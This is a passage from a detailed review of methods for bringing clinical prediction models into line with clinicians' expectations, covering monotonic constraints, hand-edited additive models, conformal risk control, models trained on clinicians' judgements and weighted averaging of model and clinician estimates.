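Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested such constraints on a model that predicts whether a man will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. They used American cancer registry data on 85,432 men who were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiotherapy. About 75% were alive ten years later. The model used 23 inputs, including age, cancer stage, treatment, insurance and household income in the patient's area.

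To find out what clinicians expected, the researchers sent them a survey. It asked what an increase in each input would do to the chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. Five clinicians replied. The researchers kept the inputs on which a majority expected survival always to move in one direction, then discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. They ended up with nine, all of which should lower survival as they rise:

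- age and other illnesses
- PSA level
- four measures of how far the cancer has spread
- two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look

The unconstrained model broke these expectations even after training on data from 68,345 men. Its partial dependence plots for tumour stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern went up and down, sometimes erratically, both where data were plentiful and where they were scarce. The constraints removed these reversals and left the AUROC unchanged at 0.77.

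The researchers also trained both kinds of model on smaller samples, from 100 to 8,000 men, drawing 300 random samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy only with 100 or 200 men, samples so small that a model easily fits noise. With larger samples, the two kinds of model performed equally well.

The two models still differed, however, in their predictions, their ranking of patients and their SHAP values. These differences shrank as the samples grew, then levelled off above zero, so more data alone did not bring the unconstrained model into line with the clinicians.

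As a check, the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival had to rise with age, stage and the other seven constrained inputs. Accuracy fell at every sample size, which shows that imposing wrong constraints can make a model less accurate. But the test was coarse, because it reversed all nine constraints at once, several of them on strong predictors. It doesn't show that a single wrong constraint on a minor input would noticeably reduce accuracy.

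The clinicians also had to judge the effect of raising one of the nine inputs while the others stayed fixed. Few real patients fit that comparison, since several inputs overlap and the overall stage group depends largely on the separate stage measures. Clinicians' experience is therefore a less direct guide here than it seems.

The study covers one disease in one registry, and it did not test whether the constrained model leads to better care. An equal AUROC also does not show that the model's estimates are closer to the truth.

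### Whether clinicians preferred the constrained model

Chatbot developers often show people two answers, ask which is better and train the chatbot on their choices. Vallon and colleagues wanted to know whether this could work for risk models, which output only a number. Clinicians would first need to be able to tell which of two models is better from their predictions for individual patients.

Six clinicians judged 36 patients each, 216 in total. For every patient they saw two bar charts, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model, each showing the SHAP values of that model's five most important inputs. They chose the chart that seemed to show the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed. The researchers had trained these models on only 400 men and deliberately included many patients for whom the two explanations differed widely.

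The clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the explanations differed more. For each extra unit of difference between the SHAP values, the odds of choosing that model rose by about a third (an increase of 0.29 in the log-odds, p = 0.031). The researchers take this as first evidence that feedback from clinicians could be used to train risk models.

That seems optimistic. The clinicians chose the constrained model for only 103 of the 216 patients (47.7%, 95% interval 41% to 54%), and they were no more confident when they chose it than when they chose the other. If they had only been unable to tell similar explanations apart, they should have picked at random for those patients and favoured the constrained model for the rest, which would put the total above half. The total was slightly below half, which, together with the upward trend, implies that they leaned towards the unconstrained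 model when the explanations were similar. This may be chance, but the clinicians' choices are still a poor basis for training a model.

Only one clinician judged each patient, so the experiment can't show whether two clinicians would have made the same choice. The analysis allowed for differences between pairs of models but apparently not between the six clinicians. The task may also have been nearly impossible for some patients, because a chart for one man shows only his own stage, while a reversal in the effect of stage is obvious from a curve that covers all stages.

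### Editing a curve by hand

Some models are simple enough for a clinician to correct directly. An additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, has the form

log-odds of the outcome = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each f is a curve for one input. Anyone can look at a curve and redraw part of it without touching the others. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer, a program for doing this on screen. A user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, make it run in one direction or delete its effect.

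A physician on the team used the program on a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 children. The curve for temperature had a peak in risk near 96°F (35.6°C) that made no physiological sense, so the physician smoothed it out. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, fearing that a child whose temperature fell in that range might miss treatment.

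The edits to breathing rate needed more care. Risk should rise as breathing gets faster, but the curve wobbled. A straight line would have removed the wobbles, but also a plateau at moderately fast rates. The physician recognised the plateau, because many children who breathe at these rates have asthma or bronchiolitis, a chest infection of small children, and few of them need treatment for sepsis. The physician therefore chose the tool that makes the smallest change needed to keep the curve from falling, which left the plateau in place.

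The team also edited the pneumonia model. Its predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, so they raised it to the level for slightly younger patients. The drop may have been due to chance, because there were few patients that old, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physicians didn't know which, but preferred a false alarm to a missed patient. Among 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 and added two false alarms, so overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. A change that small can't show whether the edit was right.

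Wang and colleagues removed the effect of asthma from the model. In the earlier invented example, this would raise the estimated risk for asthmatic patients from 8% to roughly 11%, which is safer but still far below the 25% who would die if sent home. The researchers call their edit a conservative step and say that further experiments may justify a larger one.

Editing a finished model has one advantage over deleting an input and retraining, which is that it leaves the other curves unchanged. If the model were retrained without asthma as an input, related inputs such as an inhaler prescription could pick up asthma's effect.

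Seven data scientists tried the program on a model of loan repayment. They liked it, but one worried that anybody could now add whatever relationship they wanted. Five thought that a dip in the score for applicants with very little debt made sense, because such people have little history of borrowing. Two of the five removed the dip anyway, one on the grounds that a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Edits can therefore reflect users' values as easily as their factual knowledge, and a hospital should know which of these each edit is based on.

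Others have since taken up the idea. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes a similar correction of learned curves in earthquake engineering. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can describe additive models and help find faults in them.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested this kind of help when the auditor could request a model's predictions but not see its workings. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. The language model GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A program written for the task found all 24 flaws. Its programmers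 knew what to look for, and the language model's instructions also named the three types of problem.

However, of the auditor's 1,089 checkable reports, counting the correct ones, 60% failed a check that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features that were too small to matter, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that the researchers could not find in the model. A hospital could use such an auditor to list suspicious patterns, but someone would still have to check them.

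### Comparing clinicians' rankings with the data

Clinicians can also judge a model's rules before seeing what the data show. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used records of 24,508 intensive care patients from one Boston hospital. A program turned 17 inputs into 126 rules that help predict death in hospital. Each rule describes a group, such as patients over 75 with low blood pressure and a low level of consciousness.

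Fifteen clinicians rated each group's risk against that of all patients, on a five-point scale. This took each clinician 41 minutes on average, far less than judging thousands of individual patients would. The researchers ranked the groups by the clinicians' ratings and again by actual death rates. The two rankings broadly agreed, so the researchers looked closely at the rules where the ranks differed most.

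Clinicians expected patients with very low consciousness scores to be at high risk, but fewer died than expected. This gap exposed a fault in the records. The database had given the lowest possible score to all patients with a breathing tube, because staff can't properly assess their responsiveness. Of these patients, 19% died, compared with 28% of patients without a tube who had truly low scores. The researchers noted that other users of this popular database had largely overlooked the problem.

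Another disagreement revealed a hidden confounder, a factor missing from the model's inputs that distorts the apparent effect of another. It involved the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A high ratio is healthy, yet groups with high values died more often than clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had replaced the missing values with the average, 332.6. Nearly all of these patients had no breathing tube. A rule that selected values just above 332.6 therefore excluded them and selected patients with a real measurement, about 60% of whom had a tube. Among patients with high values, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The model was using the ratio mainly as a sign of a breathing tube, while clinicians were interpreting it as a sign of how well the lungs were working.

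But some gaps came from the clinicians' mistakes. They underestimated the danger of high urea and high bilirubin, which are signs of kidney and liver trouble, and overestimated the danger of being over 80 when little else was wrong.

The researchers then trained models that relied less on the disputed rules. In one version, the penalty on a rule is

penalty = λ × (gap between the two rankings) / (spread of the clinicians' answers)

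so a rule loses more weight when clinicians contradict the data, and less when they also contradict one another. The number λ sets how far to trust the clinicians. At zero, their answers have no effect.

In a simpler version, the researchers dropped the rules on which clinicians and the model disagreed most. This made predictions worse for held-out patients in the original data, but better for a recoded version of the same patients' records and for new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. Performance fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement. Models without the disputed rules also reached their best performance with about 400 training patients instead of 800. There was no such gain when the researchers trained and tested on the newer version of the database.

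This is useful evidence that clinical knowledge can help when conditions change, though it comes from one hospital. It also means that the usual way of setting λ, by testing on data from the same source, is misleading. With enough patients, a λ of zero will perform best in such a test, because even a false clue still predicts outcomes in that data.

The automatic penalty doesn't account for why the clinicians and the data disagree, so it also weakens the rules about urea and bilirubin, where the data were right. Investigating individual gaps seems more valuable than applying the penalty. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) uses additive models to examine the problem of filled-in values, and plots the learned curve for the same oxygen ratio.

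### Adjusting a model without retraining it

A hospital that buys a commercial model usually can't retrain it or redraw its curves. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, propose to leave the model alone and widen its predictions into ranges, just far enough for the ranges to be compatible with what clinicians expect. For survival and cancer stage, the procedure would be:

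1. Take a set of patients whom the model did not train on, and give each a second, randomly chosen stage.
2. Turn the predictions for both stages into ranges by adding a margin above and below.
3. Count a contradiction if the whole range for the later stage lies above the whole range for the earlier one.
4. Choose the narrowest margins for which (contradictions + 1) / (patients + 1) is no greater than a chosen limit.

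With 999 patients and a limit of 5%, the margins can leave at most 49 contradictions. The chance of a contradiction for the next patient is then at most 5%, averaged over the random choice of patients. Overman and colleagues prove that this also limits the chance that the ranges are far from containing a set of predictions that moves in the right direction.

The researchers tested the method on engineering and other public datasets, not on patients. One model predicted a power station's output, which should fall as a measure called exhaust vacuum rises. To compare accuracy, they turned the ranges back into single predictions.

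| Model | Average squared error | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.19 | 75% |
| Adjusted, limit 10% | 10.47 | 10% |
| Adjusted, limit 5% | 11.42 | 5% |
| Adjusted, limit 1% | 14.46 | 1% |
| Constrained in training | 16.21 | 0% |

A small adjustment removed most of the contradictions with little loss of performance. In the bottom row, however, an ordinary constraint raised the error by 59%. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), which compared constrained models for predicting loan defaults, found that the loss of performance was modest and often negligible, especially on large datasets with well-chosen constraints. A constraint's effect on performance therefore has to be checked each time.

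For clinicians, a range is also an awkward answer. "Between 12% and 20%" is no help if the threshold for treatment is 15%.

Overman and colleagues also ask whether larger models and more data would make such corrections unnecessary. They analyse a simplified neural network trained on outcomes with a small, systematic error. If the error follows a more complicated pattern than the truth, a small network can't fit the error and learns only the truth, whereas a large one learns both. More data with the same error doesn't help. This is consistent with the prostate study, where the gap never closed, but the proof depends on the simplified setting.

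The original guarantee of the underlying statistical method requires that widening a range never increases the error being counted, which is true of contradictions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extend the method to errors that can increase as the range widens.

### When the surprising pattern is real

The main worry about all these methods is that they may erase something true that clinicians didn't know. A bladder cancer study shows how hard this is to judge. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 435 patients from a British trial to predict whether the cancer would return. They then worsened one input at a time for each patient and checked whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74% of the tests for tumour stage and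 90% of those for carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease.

Seven constraints taken from published risk systems removed every reversal. The AUROC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers conclude that the constraints corrected the model without worsening its performance.

But the pattern was present in the data. The cancer came back in 45% of patients at the earliest stage, 28% at the next stage and 19% of those whose stage was carcinoma in situ. Abbas and colleagues suspect that patients with worse disease received more intensive treatment, as in the asthma case, but the trial had no suitable measure of treatment to test this. They also cite evidence that, under long-term treatment with BCG, an immune therapy, stage predicts whether the cancer progresses or kills, while other factors predict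 whether it returns. Stage may therefore predict recurrence only weakly, although that alone wouldn't explain why recurrence was less common in patients with worse disease.

The constraints nearly eliminated the influence of stage on the model's predictions, rather than making advanced cancer raise the predicted risk. Stage fell to 17th of 18 inputs in importance, ahead of only carcinoma in situ. The model recovered its accuracy from other inputs, including whether the patient had received an initial course of treatment, so part of the same pattern may have persisted through that input.

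In this trial the constraint removed a strong regularity and the AUROC didn't change, so an unchanged AUROC doesn't prove that a constraint removed only noise. Removing the regularity may still be right if doctors will use the model to decide who can safely have less treatment. But, as with asthma, neither version of the model estimates what would happen to a patient with advanced disease who received less treatment.

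Liu and Yang give a rough estimate of how often a model's unexpected relationships are real. Their language model listed 601 such relationships in the eight unaltered stroke models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Among those that also passed a check on the training data, 33% held. All 17 of the established relationships they tested held. Some of the unexpected relationships that failed may have been real effects too weak to confirm, but much of what a flexible model contains beyond familiar risk factors seems to be noise.

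This supports constraints on well-established risk factors, provided the expected shape of the relationship is right. In the same stroke data, both low and high blood pressure are associated with worse outcomes. A rule that risk may only rise with blood pressure would stop the model from capturing the higher risk at low blood pressure.

A constraint on direction also assumes little. The intensive care clinicians seem to have misjudged how much urea and age matter, but not whether they are bad signs. A method that uses clinicians' views on the size of a risk, as the penalty on disputed rules does, will add more of their errors to the model than one that uses only their views on its direction.

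### Checks before accepting a change

Agreement among clinicians is a sensible minimum requirement for building a belief into the model, but a majority of a five-person panel can be only three people, and a whole profession can be mistaken. Published evidence is a useful second source. It also helps to ask clinicians before they see the model's curve, as Vallon and Gennatas and their colleagues did, because people who have already seen a strange dip can usually think of a reason for it.

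Developers should then compare the altered model with the original on patients that neither was trained on. A large loss of accuracy, as at the power station, is a reason to question the belief behind the constraint. Developers can learn little from a negligible loss unless they also look separately at the patients whose estimates changed most, since 28 people over 100 barely affect an average of thousands. Data from later years or other hospitals make a better test. When Abbas and colleagues tested their model on groups of hospitals left out of training, the AUROC was 0.721 with or without the constraints, so the constraints neither harmed nor improved the model's performance at new hospitals.

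Someone also has to find out why each pattern arose, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the pattern is noise, a constraint is appropriate. If it comes from a data error, such as a miscoded consciousness score, the error needs correcting in the database, where it may be affecting other models too. If it comes from treatment, a constraint can hide it, but only evidence about similar patients who were treated differently can provide the correct risk estimate. If the effect is real, it should stay in the model, and clinicians should be told about it.

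GAM Changer records every edit and lets users undo it, which is worth copying in other methods. If nobody can explain a pattern the model has learned, a hospital could run the edited and unedited models on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions, then follow up the patients for whom the two disagree. There may be few such patients, so it could take years to find out which model is more accurate.

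## Training and testing models on clinicians' judgements

The constraints and hand-edited curves put a few clinical beliefs into models that still learned mainly from patients' outcomes. A developer can go much further and train a model to predict clinicians' opinions of patients rather than outcomes. In an early and influential test, formulas that copied clinicians were slightly more accurate than the clinicians.

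### A formula that copies a clinician

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist read 861 psychiatric patients' results on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated on an 11-step scale how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly one or the other. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression to predict their ratings from the questionnaire's 11 scores, without using the diagnoses.

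| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula copying the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula copying that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula for predicting the diagnosis | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so none of these predictions was very good. But for 25 of the 29 psychologists, the copy predicted more accurately than the psychologist did. When Goldberg built each copy from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the copies were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

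He attributes this to human inconsistency. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate a profile 6 on Monday and an identical one 8 on Friday. The formula gives both profiles the same rating, somewhere in between, so it keeps the psychologist's general approach but removes the random variation.

The formula also loses something, because it only adds up scores and can't reproduce a judgement such as "this score matters only if that one is high". An equation from earlier research on judgement shows how the gain and the loss compare:

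psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

copy's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best additive formula predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how well an additive formula predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and C measures whether their errors are related.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The copy's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist gets only 77% of that, 0.24, plus about 0.05 from insight that the copy lacks. The total is 0.29, close to the observed 0.28. So the psychologists' extra insight added some accuracy, but less than they lost by departing from their own rules.

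Goldberg inferred the inconsistency rather than measuring it by having anyone rate the same profile twice. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argues that even additive formulas with random weights can beat real judges, as long as each weight has the correct sign. If so, copying a particular psychologist's weights may matter less than it seems, and experts contribute mainly by knowing which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. This fits the intensive care clinicians' ratings, which were a better guide to the direction of a risk than to its size.

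Many studies have made such comparisons. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* warns that earlier reviews did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates. It is therefore safer to treat the gain in the MMPI study as an example than as a typical figure.

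Copying a clinician preserves the mistakes that the clinician makes consistently, and averaging many clinicians preserves the mistakes they share. Averaging all 29 psychologists had already removed most of the random variation in their judgements, so copying the average brought no further gain. The average still predicted the diagnosis considerably less accurately than the formula did (0.35 against 0.44), presumably in part because the psychologists shared misconceptions about what the scores mean. Goldberg recommended copying clinicians only where there are no usable records of the outcome, and fitting the formula to those records where they exist.

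### Eight doctors and one guideline

A developer who wants a model to match clinical opinion must also decide whose opinion to use. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked eight doctors in Portugal to read 30 invented outpatient notes and place each patient in one of three categories of cardiovascular risk. Three senior cardiologists had agreed on the reference answers after initially disagreeing about three of the notes.

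The researchers measured agreement with a quadratic-weighted kappa, which treats large errors as much worse than small ones. Placing a patient one category away from the reference answer incurs a penalty of 1, and two categories away a penalty of 4. Then

weighted kappa = 1 − (actual penalty / penalty expected by chance)

The eight doctors' scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and pooling all 240 of their answers gave 0.52. All eight were qualified and had more than three years' experience, but a model trained on the highest-scoring doctor's answers would learn something very different from one trained on the lowest-scoring doctor's.

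Eleven language models did the same task and scored from 0.40 to 0.69. Ferreira Santos and colleagues write that five equalled or exceeded the doctors' pooled score, but their results table shows eight. Whichever count is right, the comparison is uncertain because it used only 30 notes. The best model, GPT-4o, had an interval of 0.44 to 0.84, which overlapped heavily with the doctors' interval of 0.28 to 0.67. Newer models have since overtaken all 11.

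This kind of variation is a poor reason to train a model on more doctors' answers, because the task has a correct method. For 20 of the 30 patients, the European guideline sets the category from SCORE2, a published formula that uses age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The language models extracted these facts almost perfectly but often miscalculated the score or chose a category that didn't match it. When the researchers entered the extracted facts into a spreadsheet, weighted kappa for those patients rose from 0.15–0.61 to 0.85–0.90. A hospital that wants guideline categories should use the formula, because a model trained on the eight doctors' answers would learn their mistakes.

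None of this shows which doctor would best predict heart attacks, since the patients were invented and had no outcomes.

### Cases on which emergency physicians split

Often no risk calculator exists. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 20 emergency physicians judge how urgently people needed care, based on patients' online posts, messages to doctors, chatbot conversations and short case descriptions. They could choose monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. They could also choose a label between two neighbouring levels. Five of them independently rated each of 667 cases.

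For this many raters the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like weighted kappa:

alpha = 1 − (disagreement between raters of the same case / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha compares the physicians with one another, without a reference answer, and it also weights disagreements by the square of the distance between two ratings. It was 0.545 for all 667 cases, 0.863 for the 450 that the researchers classed as having a consensus, and 0.041 for the 217 they classed as ambiguous.

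The figure of 0.041 means that the physicians agreed barely more than they would by chance, but this is expected because the researchers selected the cases in that group for high disagreement. The share of cases that qualified, about a third, is more informative, though it depends on the researchers' rule. They classed a case as ambiguous if the average squared distance between pairs of ratings was above 0.75. If three physicians say "24 to 48 hours" and two say "emergency department now", the average is 0.6 and the case counts as a consensus. If four say "24 to 48 hours" and one says "monitor at home", the average is 1.6 and the case counts as ambiguous.

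Twelve language models then answered each case five times. On the ambiguous cases, their answers were more concentrated than the physicians'. Matching the physicians' spread would require moving a model's answers by 0.8 to 1.0 urgency levels on average. When the researchers pooled the answers of three leading models, more than half fell on a single level in 91% of the ambiguous cases, whereas the physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8%.

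Some of this difference is expected, because asking one model five times is more like asking one doctor five times than asking five doctors. In the MMPI study, consistency was the copy's main advantage. But a patient who gets the same firm answer every time cannot tell that five emergency physicians would have disagreed about it.

For 20 of the most disputed cases, Linzmayer and colleagues asked another emergency physician to choose a level and then assess a language model's description of what made the case uncertain. The physician rated every description at least 4 out of 5, but agreed with the model's choice of level in only 10 cases and with the panel's middle rating in 6. In one case, someone had walked through a doorway near a bat. The physician and the model agreed that the question was whether the bat could have touched the person's skin, but the physician thought the person could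 stay at home, while the model chose the emergency department.

A doctor on the phone would ask about the bat. Part of the disagreement in such a test comes from missing facts, so finding out what to ask is more useful than reproducing the disagreement.

### Agreement as a test of a model

Researchers sometimes use clinicians' opinions to test a model trained on patient outcomes. Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, trained a neural network to predict death from the records of 7,537 intensive care patients. Its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for a regression. The researchers then asked five physicians to rate the clinical relevance of 30 risk factors from 1 to 5. The physicians' ratings agreed more closely with the importance the neural network gave each factor than with the regression's weights.

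This is mildly reassuring, but the test may have favoured the network. The researchers chose the 30 factors by sampling from the top, middle and bottom of the network's own ranking, which guaranteed a wide spread in its scores but not in the regression's. Relevance is also a loose standard, because it doesn't distinguish factors that raise risk from those that lower it. A model that had wrongly learned to treat asthma as protective in pneumonia would still score it as relevant, as a physician would.

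### Votes, shares and settled answers

When clinicians disagree, a developer who trains a model on their opinions has to combine them into one target, usually by majority vote. Suppose that 60% of emergency physicians would send patients with a certain record to hospital. A randomly chosen panel of five will have a majority for hospital 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. A larger panel therefore makes the label more stable, but it also makes the label almost certain to be "hospital" when only a modest majority of physicians would choose it.

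Training on the share of physicians who chose each answer avoids this. The model would learn to output 60%, and a user could see that opinion is divided. But this 60% is not a risk estimate. The physicians might all believe that 3% of such patients have something dangerous and still split, because some would accept that risk and others would not. Someone who read the 60% as the chance of a serious illness would then overestimate it by a factor of 20.

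An adjudicated consensus, in which clinicians discuss a case until they agree, can correct oversights, such as a diagnosis that one of them missed in the notes. It is a sensible target where a guideline or further evidence can resolve the dispute, as with the cardiologists' three contested notes. It is less convincing for cases like the bat, where another group might agree on a different answer. If developers keep only the final answer, they discard the evidence that the case was difficult.

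Another approach is to ask clinicians which of two patients is at higher risk. In work that supplied some of the AcuityBench cases, Gatto and colleagues treat triage of patients' messages as this kind of pairwise ranking. Preference training, which developers use for chatbots, can learn from such choices. A common version gives each patient a score s and assumes that

P(clinician ranks A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

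Training adjusts the scores to fit the clinicians' choices. Comparing two patients may be easier than giving either a percentage risk, and is probably easier than choosing between two models' explanations, as clinicians did in the prostate cancer study. But the equation uses only the differences between scores, so adding 2 to every patient's score would not change its result. Comparisons alone can therefore rank patients, but the developer still needs outcomes to estimate a risk such as 12%.

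### Using clinicians' decisions only where they would agree

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose training models on both recorded outcomes and experts' decisions. Their method addresses the problem of proxy labels, where the recorded outcome only stands in for what clinicians want to predict. Emergency staff, for example, want to identify everyone who needs prompt care, but the hospital's data may show only who was later admitted. The method uses experts' past decisions as labels in cases where nearly all experts would decide alike, and recorded outcomes in all other cases.

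Usually only one expert has seen each case, so the researchers have to infer whether others would have agreed:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded data.
2. Find the cases where it predicts one decision with a probability of at least 95%.
3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. Drop the case if the prediction depends heavily on a few experts.
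4. Label the remaining cases with the expert's decision and all other cases with the recorded outcome.
5. Train the final model on these mixed labels.

Step 3 matters because experts don't see a random selection of cases. If one doctor sees nearly all the patients at a clinic and always admits them, the decisions will be highly predictable, but this shows only that the doctor is consistent.

In the pneumonia records, for example, if doctors almost always admit patients with asthma, the mixed label for these patients would be "needs admission", even for those who survived because of intensive care. The final model would then no longer learn that asthma makes patients safe to send home. The method can also supply a label when the outcome is unknown because doctors all agree that a test is unnecessary and never order it.

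The method can't capture what only doctors know. When a decision depends on how the patient looks, the recorded data won't predict that decision with 95% certainty, so the method uses the outcome instead. The model therefore learns how doctors respond to recorded facts, but it doesn't gain the side information found in the bleeding study.

The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the mixed labels are closer to the truth on average if experts' decisions are closer to the truth than the recorded outcomes in cases where the experts agree. This condition is nearly the same as the assumption, and they acknowledge that past decisions can't confirm it.

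To see what happens when it fails, they ran simulations that combined real vital signs from emergency patients with invented decisions by 20 triage staff. They defined the patients who truly needed priority as those who would be admitted to hospital, were over 65 or were in severe pain. The table shows how well each model identified them.

| Simulated staff | AUROC, outcomes only | AUROC, decisions only | AUROC, mixed labels |
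|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, except for one group where they guess | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Half of them turn down all women | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All turn down 80% of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All turn down every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method still works when only some staff are biased, or when bias affects only some of their decisions, because those decisions are too unpredictable to be used as labels. When all staff have the same absolute bias, the method treats it as expertise, and the model is much worse than one trained on outcomes alone.

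The 0.86 comes from a favourable setup, in which the simulated staff were very good at recognising age and pain, the needs that the hospital admissions missed. The simulation therefore shows that the method can extract such knowledge if clinicians have it, but it does not show that clinicians have it.

The researchers suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after the decisions are mixed in. In the disastrous scenario, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points. But it also shifted by 10 to 21 points in scenarios where the method did no harm, so a hospital that saw a 30-point shift could not tell whether the method had done harm.

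The 95% rule can also mislead when a decision is rare. In the heart attack study, physicians tested only 2.9% of emergency patients. A model that had learned only this average would predict "no test" for every patient with 97% certainty, so all of them would pass step 2 even if physicians had chosen whom to test at random.

The real-world test used calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, rather than patient data. Call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and the county uses a model that predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home. The researchers used 46,544 calls from before the county adopted that model. Compared with a model trained only on placements, the mixed-label model gave higher priority to calls where an investigator later confirmed the report or offered the family help, and it predicted placements about as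 well. This suggests that call workers respond to real risks that placements don't capture. However, confirming a report and offering help are also professionals' judgements, and investigators may share the call workers' assumptions, so the evidence is not fully independent.

The mixed label also makes the model's output hard to interpret. In a hospital version, "30%" would mean a 30% chance that the patient either has the recorded outcome or belongs to a group that doctors would consistently treat as high-risk. Observed rates of death or admission cannot show whether the score is well calibrated. It may be useful for deciding which patients to see first, but not for telling a patient their chance of dying.

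### When to copy and when not to

Training a model to copy clinicians is easiest to defend when nobody records the outcome. Goldberg's example is a suicide prevention centre whose staff only occasionally learn what happened to a caller. A formula that copies an experienced psychologist would at least treat similar callers alike, even at the end of a night shift. But it would also reproduce the limits of the psychologist's knowledge, which are severe for suicidal behaviour. In the MMPI study, copying raised the typical correlation by only 0.03.

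Training a model to copy clinicians' judgements can also make sense when treatment has distorted the outcomes, as with asthma and pneumonia. The doctors' view that asthma is dangerous is a better guide to who should be sent home than the death rate among asthmatic patients who received intensive care. But hardly any of these doctors had seen what happens to asthmatic patients who go home with pneumonia. Their view rests on physiology, training and experience of other illnesses, so it is good evidence that the risk is high but gives little indication of whether it is 15% or 25%.

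Where hospitals have a reliable outcome that doesn't depend much on treatment, training a model on clinicians' judgements instead mostly adds error. For example, a model trained on emergency physicians' decisions about heart tests would learn to give chest pain too much weight. If reliable outcomes are expensive to collect, a hospital could collect them for a sample of patients and check whether a model trained on clinicians' judgements predicts them. Goldberg could show that his models of psychologists' judgements beat the psychologists only because he had the diagnoses to check both against.

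Sometimes neither clinicians' judgements nor patients' outcomes are a safe target for training a model, as when doctors withdraw life support from coma patients whom they expect to die. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their method neither helps nor harms in such cases, because the judgements and the outcomes contain the same error.

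## Combining the two estimates and deciding who handles which case

A hospital can also leave the model and the clinician as they are, and either combine their estimates with a formula or decide in advance which of them will handle each kind of patient. Either way, clinicians no longer have to weigh the model's estimate against their own, which the radiologists who saw AI probabilities did badly. The gain depends largely on whether the clinician and the model make mistakes on different patients.

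### Averaging two estimates

The simplest formula is a weighted average:

combined estimate = w × model's estimate + (1 − w) × clinician's estimate

Suppose that neither estimate runs too high or too low on average, but that the model typically misses a patient's true risk by 6 percentage points and the clinician by 10. The value of averaging then depends on r, the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the two errors are unrelated. If it is close to 1, the clinician tends to overestimate the same patients as the model. The best weight on the model is

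w = (10² − r × 6 × 10) / (6² + 10² − 2r × 6 × 10)

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 82% | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 6.0 | 7.2 |

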